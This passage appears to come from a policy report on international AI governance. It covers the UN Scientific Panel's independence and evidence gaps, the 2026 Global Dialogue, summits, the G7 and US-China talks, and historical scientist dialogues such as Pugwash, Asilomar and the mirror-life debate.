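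The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but the Panel does not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. The Panel released the brief unedited so that world leaders could have it at their annual meeting in New York. An IPCC-style approval would have taken far too long. Further briefs may cover child safety, the environment and how well governance instruments work.

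### Private investment and concentration

A different criticism concerns the remedies. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the Panel deplores the power of a few firms while promoting a spread of AI that depends on their investment. A country that builds its own data centres may still rely on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The Panel says a proposed Global Fund on AI might help, but if technology firms contribute computing time, models and training to the fund, poorer countries will have more AI without gaining control over it.

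Good evidence supports part of this. The US order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026 led to an 18-day suspension, according to Tucker and colleagues. A foreign customer with its own data centre would still have lost access to the model. The UN Panel lists new markets for suppliers among the advantages of wider access.

McNeil acknowledges, however, that the Panel draws the same distinction between access and control. The Panel points out that a producer cannot revoke a model whose weights a country has downloaded, and suggests that countries form coalitions to pool data, money and computing power. It has no mandate to prescribe a redistribution of control. Refusing private investment also does not make a country independent, since it may then use foreign AI through foreign data centres, with fewer people at home who understand it.

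The reply is less convincing about the Global Fund. Money from a firm is a much smaller problem than free use of its models, because a country can spend the money elsewhere. The Panel could have compared these forms of support without prescribing either.

### Independence from governments

Countries bargained over how independent the Panel would be. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a greater say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel on administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

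The developing countries' concern was reasonable, because a member's nationality does not guarantee that she works under the conditions her country faces. The Panel's list, *Panel Members*, shows that the members from Senegal, Iran, Egypt and Nigeria hold posts at universities in the United States, Switzerland and Canada. They may know their home countries very well, but a formal link would have let those countries raise a neglected topic themselves. It would also have given every other government the same opportunity, including those with leading developers to protect.

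The richer countries mostly got what they wanted. António Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they would set their own priorities and working methods, the United Nations reported. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government. In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether states would filter the Panel's findings. According to the September press release, the findings are not subject to UN review or approval, which answers much of that question.

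The Panel still has some ties to governments. One member chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, have given the Panel money or in-kind support, but the Panel has not said how much each gave or on what conditions. According to Oweke, states did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone. The office now coordinates the secretariat, though the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content.

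### Independence from firms

Oweke reports wide agreement that the Panel needs to be protected from large technology companies. Yet he counts four members whose main jobs are at such companies in the United States. The list of members includes people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

People from industry know things that academics do not. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, industry engineers sat on the panels that assessed substitutes for the banned chemicals, and their practical knowledge helped governments tighten the rules. Employees of AI companies can likewise explain how developers test and release models. But they owe their employers confidentiality, so they cannot give the Panel the facts that outsiders most need.

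Four of the Panel's 40 members cannot outvote the rest, but votes may not determine what the report says. The report represents a "broad consensus", and the Panel does not explain how many objections it takes to change a sentence. Tucker and colleagues complain that this hides disagreement, although the Panel's task is to document disagreement as well as consensus. If readers cannot see where the members disagreed, they cannot tell whether the four disagreed with the others.

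Readers have no way of telling who drafted the report's passage on open-source AI. It describes open-source AI as a critical pillar of modern technology and names models from Meta, Google and the Russian bank Sberbank, where Neznamov is a managing director. This is not evidence of improper influence, since any fair history would probably mention Meta's models, and the same passage warns that open models are hard to control.

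The resolution that created the Panel requires members to disclose conflicts of interest. The public list of members includes their jobs but no declarations. Tucker and colleagues describe how other bodies handle conflicts: the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms. They want public declarations, rules on when a member must step aside, and pooled funding, so that no donor funds a particular piece of work. Declarations would cost little and could be in place before the 2027 report.

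The EU has stricter rules for the panel of up to 60 experts that helps enforce the AI Act. Each expert must publish a declaration of interests and have no conflict of interest with a provider of general-purpose AI, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so an employee of Google DeepMind or Meta would be very unlikely to qualify.

### What published research leaves out

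Even an independent panel that reviews existing research depends on what others publish. If developers publish selectively, reading more studies does not correct the bias. Suppose a type of model gives useful help with 10% of dangerous requests, and each study tries 100 requests. Results will vary by chance around 10%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If developers publish only the results below 10%, the published studies will average about 7.6%. A panel that reads 10 such studies would put the true rate between roughly 6.5% and 8.7%. With 100 studies, the range would narrow to between 7.2% and 8.0%, making the panel more certain of a wrong answer.

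Tucker and colleagues see a related problem in the *Preliminary Report*. The Panel warns that developers test their own models, but it relies heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them for its claims about what AI can do. It does not say how it corrects for this, though it could not correct for much without knowing what the developers left out.

The brief on Hugging Face shows what a panel can and cannot do. METR's published findings did not cover how training had produced the agents' behaviour. The Panel could compare the incident with wider research on training, but OpenAI still holds the best evidence about this case.

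The Panel's list of gaps in the evidence does not show this problem either, because it does not separate questions that nobody can answer from questions that a developer or a security agency could already answer. The list covers matters such as productivity, jobs and the supply chain, where research has yet to give a clear answer.

### Confidential access and commissioned tests

The EU's panel has a partial solution. If a third of its members agree, it can ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse the request. A simple majority of the panel can also issue an alert about a dangerous model, which allows the Commission to use its powers of investigation. Individual experts may take part in evaluating models. All of this depends on a regulator with legal powers, and the UN Panel has no such regulator.

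The UN Panel could instead seek voluntary agreements under which members read unpublished results in confidence. This would let it correct some of the bias in the published record. But even if each of the 40 members had only a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak would be about 33%. Some of the readers would also work for the developer's competitors. Limiting access to five members would reduce the chance of a leak to about 5%, but the other 35 would then have to approve findings whose basis they had not seen, and the public would have to accept them on the same terms. A developer that can choose what to show might also use the Panel's name to lend weight to a favourable selection of results.

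Commissioned tests would produce evidence that others could check. The Panel might write the questions and have government institutes or nonprofits run the tests. But its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so states might have to change the resolution, which would probably be hard given the American objections. The Panel would also have to judge the results of tests it had designed, and would need far more money, probably from the same few donors.

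Climate science offers a way around the mandate. The IPCC commissions no research, but climate modelling groups around the world agree on a common set of experiments and run them in time for its reports. AI safety institutes could do the same if the Panel announced its main questions a year ahead. But climate modellers mostly own their models, while the institutes need a developer's permission to test a closed model before release or with its safeguards off. Open models would therefore get most of the testing, and might look more dangerous than closed ones simply because more people had tested them.

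A more modest step, within the Panel's present mandate, would be to ask developers and governments specific questions and publish the questions with a note of who had answered. States would then know that a result probably exists and who holds it. Some developers might stop cooperating with the Panel to avoid appearing on such a list, and security agencies would probably not reply.

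## Talks among governments

The UN Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every UN member may discuss it. Governments also talk about AI at summits, in the G7 group of rich democracies and in meetings between the United States and China. Participants in the smaller forums tend to know more about frontier AI, but these forums leave out most of the countries it affects.

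### The first Global Dialogue

Under UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, the Dialogue runs for up to two days a year alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. Negotiators made the limit to non-military uses explicit in a June 2025 draft, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

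UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first Dialogue. Consultations began in January 2026 and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a repost of the UN's press release, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. A government with few specialists can do little about the safety of a model made abroad, which may explain part of the difference. The rankings cover only those who chose to write, so they don't measure wider opinion. The UN also reported a consensus that the process should continue, because more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, asked for this.

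The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and sources give different attendance figures. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists delegations from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* adds that there were more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the same number of participants but more than 170 countries. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend, or who came without a delegation. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, write that all 193 member states sat at the same table, but by the UN's count at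 least 30 were absent.

The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. A digest of it, the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries build capacity and don't merely gain access.
- Closing the gaps in computing power, data and skills will take investment and cooperation.
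- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these, and none of them concerns what developers should tell anyone.

### Speeches without replies

The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second day, records the governments' session, in which the chair called ministers and officials from a list left over from the day before. Germany, the EU, Chad, Thailand, Indonesia, Chile, the Maldives, Rwanda and Iraq spoke one after another, and none took up a point another had made. The chair thanked each speaker and reminded delegations that they could email their texts.

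The panel discussion just before had been livelier. A panellist who works with AI companies, and who had no government's position to defend, built on a colleague's argument for risk-based regulation by adding that each industry has its own risks.

Lack of time alone makes it difficult for delegations to reply to one another in a universal meeting. If each of 163 delegations spoke for three minutes, the speeches would take more than eight hours, but the programme gave governments an hour and a half that afternoon. In the thematic sessions, too, states and others signed up in advance to speak, according to the United Nations.

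Prepared speeches are somewhat useful because a ministry has to settle on a position to write one, and other governments can then see who might be an ally. But such speeches are a poor way to change minds, because a minister who hears a good argument in the room cannot easily depart from a text her government has approved.

The first Dialogue also had nothing to decide. The co-chairs wrote the summary on their own authority, so no state could veto it and none has to follow it. That could have freed them to set out the disagreements in detail, but they also had to keep every member state on board. Joris de Mooij points out in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) that the choice of themes was part of that effort.

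### Where positions met

Speakers agreed most readily about access to AI. Chad's minister complained that very few actors control the development of AI and asked for financial help suited to each country's means. The Maldives wanted countries with frontier AI to build "a bridge, not a wall". Indonesia asked for computing resources and for AI in local languages, and summed up its position as "capacity before compliance". The EU also called for widely accessible AI.

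Access can mean several things, however. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, said that countries have the right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). At an AI summit in India in February, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said that the gold standard in AI is made in America. China and the United States each want other countries to use AI, and each would prefer that they use its own. A country that accepts either offer may be able to use a model without learning anything about how its developer tested it.

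Protecting children also had wide support. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warned that AI can manipulate and exploit them. Iraq's minister made their protection one of three pillars of governance. Indonesia described a rule that keeps children under 16 off high-risk platforms. The rule had reportedly closed five million accounts in five months. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety for AI.

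Part of the reason may be that governments can see harm to children in their own schools and hospitals, whereas they depend on developers to learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Rules to protect children also pose little threat to anyone's military or commercial lead. Agreement on these rules is useful in itself, but it is therefore weak evidence of whether governments will agree on rules for frontier AI.

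### Where positions parted

On EJIL: Talk!, the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared the national statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to AI grounded in international human rights law. Türkiye, Japan and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The scholars conclude that the issue divides governments.

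The division may be smaller than this suggests. A bloc's statement contains only what all its members will accept. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, and so does Indonesia, whose minister said that human rights must remain at the heart of AI governance. Japan belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, which called at the time of the Dialogue for governance anchored in human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. A government that leaves a phrase out of a short speech doesn't necessarily oppose it. Still, the co-chairs' wording, that human rights "must be considered", would commit a state to much less than the EU wants.

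Governments disagreed more plainly about institutions. The United States took part at working level, and Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, stressed AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Kratsios had already criticised the Dialogue by name, complaining in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that such forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", and urged each country to regulate for its own people (Anews, *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’*, 2026). A State Department official saw value in coordinating on actual harms, so the United States objects more to common rules than to cooperation in general (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards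 but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. It is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Global Times, accuses Washington of wanting to keep the power to set the rules.

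Each position suits the country that holds it. The United States has most of the computing power, so it would have the most to give up under common rules. China can expect more support at the UN than in groups led by the United States. Other governments therefore have a reason to ask for evidence, though self-interest doesn't make either argument wrong. For frontier AI, much of that evidence is in the same two countries.

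### When states change their minds

In *"Let's Argue!"* (2000), the political scientist Thomas Risse described when states might do more than bargain. He distinguished among bargaining, following a rule because it seems appropriate, and arguing, his term for deliberation that aims at what is true or right. He expected states to argue when they are unsure of the facts or of their own interests, share enough assumptions to understand each other, treat each other as equals and meet often in informal settings.

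One of Risse's examples is German unification. In May 1990, the American president, George H. W. Bush, argued to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that a united Germany could choose to stay in NATO, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both accepted at Helsinki in 1975 that states may choose their own alliances. Gorbachev agreed, to the dismay of his advisers. Risse treats this as persuasion, but bargaining probably explains part of the result, since the Soviet Union badly needed money and West Germany soon provided a good deal of it.

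Researchers face this difficulty in any negotiation, because they cannot observe why a negotiator gave way. Nicole Deitelhoff and Harald Müller studied arguing in multilateral negotiations and reported in *Theoretical Paradise – Empirically Lost?* (2005) that they could not reliably tell sincere arguments from tactical ones by analysing what delegates said.

In *The Discursive Process of Legalization* (2009), Deitelhoff later studied the negotiation that created the International Criminal Court. She traced how the idea of a strong, independent court, which only a minority supported at first, won over most states by 1998. Its advocates were mainly small and medium-sized countries and campaign groups, which had little to offer in exchange, so bargaining is a weak explanation for the shift. In the final vote, 120 states supported the court, 21 abstained and 7 opposed it, including the United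 States and China. Arguments can apparently win over a large majority without persuading the states whose cooperation matters most. Deitelhoff chose a case in which positions had shifted a lot, so her study cannot show how often such shifts happen.

Daniel Naurin's *Most Common When Least Important* (2010) covers more ordinary negotiations. Naurin surveyed national officials in the working groups of the EU's Council of Ministers and found that deliberation was most common when the least was at stake. The officials were describing their own behaviour and may have described it too favourably, but that would not easily explain why they reported less deliberation on important matters.

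The law of the sea negotiations come closest to the problem of private information. In the late 1970s, states disagreed over how much companies should pay for mining metals from the deep seabed, and few delegations could judge what a mine would earn. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model of a mining project. James Sebenius, who worked for the American delegation, describes its effects in *The Computer as Mediator* (1981). Delegates could test each proposal and see, for example, that large upfront fees might make a mine unprofitable when the same total paid later out of profits would not. Countries on both sides came to rely on the model and revised their proposals.

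The United States still refused to sign the treaty in 1982, largely because of its rules on seabed mining, and states dropped the detailed payment terms in 1994, before any commercial mining had begun. A shared source of facts helped delegates who wanted a deal reach one, but it could not keep a later American government in the agreement or predict metal prices.

The Global Dialogue meets some of Risse's conditions, since governments are unsure what frontier AI will do and they meet as formal equals. But two days of public speeches a year do not provide frequent informal contact. Persuasion is more likely during the months of consultation between sessions, when officials can report an argument to their capitals and return with new instructions. The UN publishes the national statements, so anyone will be able to compare the 2026 statements with those from 2027. A changed position would not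 prove persuasion, since a new government or a trade deal could also explain it, but if hardly any positions change, there cannot have been much persuasion.

### Summits, the G7 and the two largest powers

Britain held the first AI summit in 2023, and South Korea, France and India have held the main ones since. The host chooses the guests and the agenda. At the first summit, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the second, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing those risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit. The emphasis has shifted from safety to "action" and then to "impact". Kratsios welcomed this change at the summit in India, though he suspected it was mostly cosmetic.

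Some of the preparation for these summits looks more like deliberation than the summits do. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier describe a working group for the Paris summit in which 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups met for seven months to look for points of consensus. Members had time to answer one another and could question the companies directly, but the United States still did not sign the declaration.

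The G7 wrote a voluntary code for developers in 2023, known as the Hiroshima process, and companies can report publicly on how they follow it. The reporting system was updated in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from their June summit in Évian, France, did not mention the process. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral joined the leaders for a working lunch. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on children's online safety, and discussed sharing information about incidents. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part as guests. Guests can hear the discussion, but whether they are invited again depends on the next year's host.

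The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials saw the talks as a chance to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing can presumably see this too, which gives it a reason to say little. The two sides discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

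On 25 September, two days after Kratsios rejected global governance at the Security Council, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The channel will help only if developers tell their own governments about incidents, and OpenAI's delay over the Medicare portal shows that governments cannot count on this.

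| Forum | Who takes part | Openness | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | 163 national delegations in 2026, with firms and civil society | Public sessions, published statements | Co-chairs' summary that binds nobody |
| AI summits | Those the host invites | Public speeches, private drafting | Declarations, companies' voluntary pledges |
| G7 | Seven countries and the EU, with guests | Private talks, published declarations | Voluntary code for developers, company reports, declarations |
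| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Private | Incident channel, announced but little known |

Bilateral talks can also take up subjects that the Global Dialogue excludes. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Iraqi minister spoke in Geneva against lethal AI, and Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons, but the Dialogue has no mandate to take up either issue.

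### What a small forum knows and whom it leaves out

Suppose 12 states are considering whether to restrict a type of AI model. Two have seen the test results and know that the model is dangerous. Each state would have a net gain of 2 from the restriction if the model is dangerous and a net loss of 1 if it is not. The other ten states put the chance of danger at 20%, so each expects a net loss of 0.4 (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4) and votes against the restriction. The group therefore rejects a restriction that would have benefited all 12 states.

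The two informed states would not make that mistake on their own. But they might adopt a different rule that gives each of them 3 and takes 1 from each of the others. The total loss is 4, but neither informed state has a reason to object because both gain, and the states that lose are excluded from the talks. The universal forum includes those states, but it goes wrong because most of its members lack the information.

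Even if a small forum has the right members, they may not share their information with each other. A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme that can give the federal government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. Tanner and colleagues note that the process for deciding which models the scheme covers is classified. American officials might therefore know things about a model that they could not tell China, or even their G7 allies.

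The few states that have the facts could examine them in private and then give everyone their conclusions, with enough evidence to check them. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise suggested a similar division for companies, between what they should tell the public and what they should give only to institutions and evaluators. In Geneva the EU said that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of timely information-sharing across borders. Other states would still depend on what the informed states chose to pass on, but they could at least use the Global Dialogue to ask publicly for more.

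### Is a universal forum worth having?

Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) thinks the Dialogue lacked a purpose. *The Internet Had a North Star* recalls that the internet's designers wanted any network to be able to connect to any other, and built standards and institutions around that aim. Governments have no such aim for AI, since they disagree about whether to speed it up, restrain it or share it.

The comparison is a little unfair to AI. Engineers could use the internet's aim to judge whether a standard was good, but governments never agreed on what they wanted, and Komaitis himself says they still disagree bitterly about censorship and surveillance. States can also support the same rule for different reasons. A government worried about losing control of AI and another worried about bank fraud could both want prompt notice when an AI agent breaks into a computer system.

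Komaitis's other criticisms are harder to answer. He argues that the UN consulted companies, engineers and civil society without sharing any power with them, and that delegates avoided conflict by giving little attention to monopolies, job losses, surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told him that some major frontier developers had stayed away. Governments will find it easy to agree in a universal forum that lacks both the difficult subjects and the people who know most about them. Komaitis warns that the disagreements will then move to capitals, boardrooms and smaller negotiations, where fewer countries are present.

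Ayalew and his co-authors found no common ground on human rights or basic principles of governance. They found very little in the statements about where states might keep AI from threatening peace and security. They think the Dialogue could deliver commitments only on access to AI and the ability to govern the terms of that access.

De Mooij makes the case for the UN in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Many forums discuss AI, but the UN brings all countries together on formally equal terms, with companies and civil society taking part in public. He concedes that this inclusiveness makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. Stokel-Walker reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (2026) that Annalena Baerbock, who was president of the General Assembly, called agreement among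 193 states "almost impossible".

The critics and de Mooij disagree less than they seem to. De Mooij singles out the protection of children as a recurring theme, while Ayalew and his co-authors single out access, and both are narrower than a common purpose for AI. De Mooij's argument is strongest on who should be heard, but it does not show that a universal forum will make better decisions. Better decisions would depend on information that the Dialogue has no power to demand.

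### The second Dialogue

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, appointed on 16 October 2026, are the ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Their task is harder than López and Tammsaar's because resolution 79/325 requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

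The resolution does not say how states are to agree. If they follow the usual UN practice of consensus, one determined government can block a text that the others accept, and Kratsios's speech suggests that the United States might do so. The co-chairs could respond with wording as general as that of the 2026 summary, or look for a few specific subjects on which states might agree. Civil society groups have asked for much more. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists the prohibitions they wanted in the first summary, including bans on biometric mass surveillance and on AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

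Notification of serious incidents looks like a more promising subject. The Global Times commentary proposed it for cooperation between China and the United States, the G7 leaders discussed sharing such information, and the EU stressed it in Geneva. Countries without developers would also get information they now lack. But Washington has so far chosen to handle incidents through a channel to Beijing, and might see no need for a wider one.

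The co-chairs also have to decide how to use the UN Panel's work. De Mooij suggests that it should guide the consultations from the start, so that governments see the findings before the Dialogue. But most of the consultations will be over before the next annual report appears, so delegates will have to rely mainly on the preliminary report and the shorter briefs. The review in September may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

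## Talks among scientists outside official channels

The American and Chinese governments held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years after May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In that time, leading Chinese and Western AI scientists met three times and signed a joint statement each time. Diplomats call such meetings Track II, to distinguish them from talks between governments.

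### How unofficial dialogue works

Participants speak for themselves and cannot commit a government to anything, even if they advise or work for one. They often meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

Suppose a government demands ten inspections a year but would settle for five. If its negotiator mentions five, the other side will treat that as the new starting point. A scientist with no authority to negotiate can ask her counterparts what five inspections would detect without her government conceding anything. She can also admit more easily than an official expert that her own side's evidence is weak. At technical talks on a nuclear test ban in 1959, American scientists stressed the limits of monitoring, while Soviet scientists used the same data to argue that monitoring would work.

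The idea then has to reach someone with power, usually through an adviser that person already trusts. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, gives the example of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. Mikhail Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat, a co-founder of the conferences, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. Two of Gorbachev's foreign policy advisers had taken part.

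Scientists can use informal talks to share tentative offers, doubts and interpretations of published evidence, but mostly not military or trade secrets, because a promise not to quote them does not release them from their duties to their employers. A government can also use these talks to mislead, since listeners may be unable to tell a scientist's private opinion from a message the government told the scientist to deliver.

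### Pugwash and the test ban

In 1955 Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and nine others called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting, which took place in 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian village where he had a lodge.

Governments were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests but could not agree on how to check compliance. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismometer. According to ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, the United States and Britain insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, while the Soviet government held that instruments outside its borders were enough. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists developed a compromise called the "black box", a sealed container of instruments that would monitor seismic activity without foreign staff.

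That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. The timing suggests that he had heard of the idea. The Americans wanted more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed in August 1963 left out underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory without black boxes.

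British Pugwash (2025) claims that the 1962 meeting influenced the treaty. Rethinking Security (2025) makes the claim in the same words, so the two count as one source. The meeting addressed the right problem and may have helped to keep the talks going, but the treaty does not include its best-known idea.

Other people were pushing for a treaty too. Pietrobon (2016) describes how Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, twice carried messages from Kennedy to Khrushchev to unblock the negotiations. The public had feared radioactive fallout since the American test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The physicist von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, cites the test ban as an example of scientists' influence, but thinks politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged.

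Karnofsky finds a fairly strong case that Pugwash mattered, because people closely involved in negotiating the 1963 treaty and the 1972 treaty on missile defences gave it direct credit. However, he was relying on a review of the literature, and *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) names the privacy of the conferences as an obstacle to research. The negotiators also cannot know what would have happened without the meetings.

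### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

The evidence from biology is better, partly because the participants let reporters attend. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and cause cancer. In July 1974, a small committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume.

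Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructs the meeting from tapes and interviews. The participants set stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous experiments. They also adopted "biological containment", the use of microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some participants changed their minds. The virologist Andrew Lewis was alone in his working group in wanting certain experiments to wait for safer carriers of the DNA, but a day later the group unanimously endorsed biological containment. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal for a pause, now called for the pause to end.

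On the last morning, only four or five people voted against the provisional statement. A committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted it the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and the restrictions stayed largely in place until the end of 1978. The statement shaped policy unusually directly because the NIH was the main funder of both the meeting and much of the research, and Berg's committee had asked it to set up the body that adopted the rules.

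Berg chose the final guest list, about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries. He invited no organisations as such. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted the absence of ecologists. Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Lawyers told the participants that the public would insist on a say, and residents of towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, were soon fighting over whether the research should go ahead.

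The organisers also left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. According to South Seattle Emerald (2025), they feared that discussing weapons would cause alarm, and argued that the 1972 convention already covered such weapons. The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, was planning secret weapons work with the same techniques. Fredrickson lists five scientists from Moscow among the participants. One of them told the final session that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

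A narrow agenda helped the Asilomar meeting reach a decision in three and a half days. The programme of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 included biological weapons and much else, and according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2025), it had too many subjects for a single focused debate. But the Asilomar organisers had left out biological weapons, the danger that participants were least able to control by improving their own laboratories.

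### Mirror life

Scientists discussing mirror life are trying to set limits on something that nobody can yet make, whereas the technique discussed at Asilomar already existed. Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Natural proteins use almost only left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria might also fail.

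In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries, including China and the United States, published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, making such organisms had been a long-term goal for several of the scientists until their own analysis persuaded them otherwise. This is some of the clearest evidence of deliberation in any of these cases, because they gave up their own goal and received nothing in return.

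Official bodies took up the warning within about a year. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) quotes the *Science* article, adopts much of its reasoning and repeats the estimate that the capability is at least a decade away. United Nations University reports that the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board argued for a dedicated global forum to define red lines. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. None of this is binding, and a biosecurity expert quoted in the same article was disappointed that no moratorium had immediately followed.

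The effect on research is harder to measure. Scientists writing for Think Global Health say that, to the best of their knowledge, all work to create mirror bacteria has stopped. But little such work was under way. BBC Science Focus mentions earlier projects with funding from the EU, the United States and China, some as recent as 2019. Researchers who give up a goal at least ten years away lose much less than those who paused experiments already in progress in 1974.

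Scientists also agree less about existing research. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, and almost nobody wants to ban them. Some scientists would not allow a mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a survey of professionals who would conduct or regulate such work. Asked whether to prohibit research explicitly aimed at mirror organisms at this stage, 27% said yes, 31% said no and 42% were unsure. Yet 80% thought governments should already be considering the matter.

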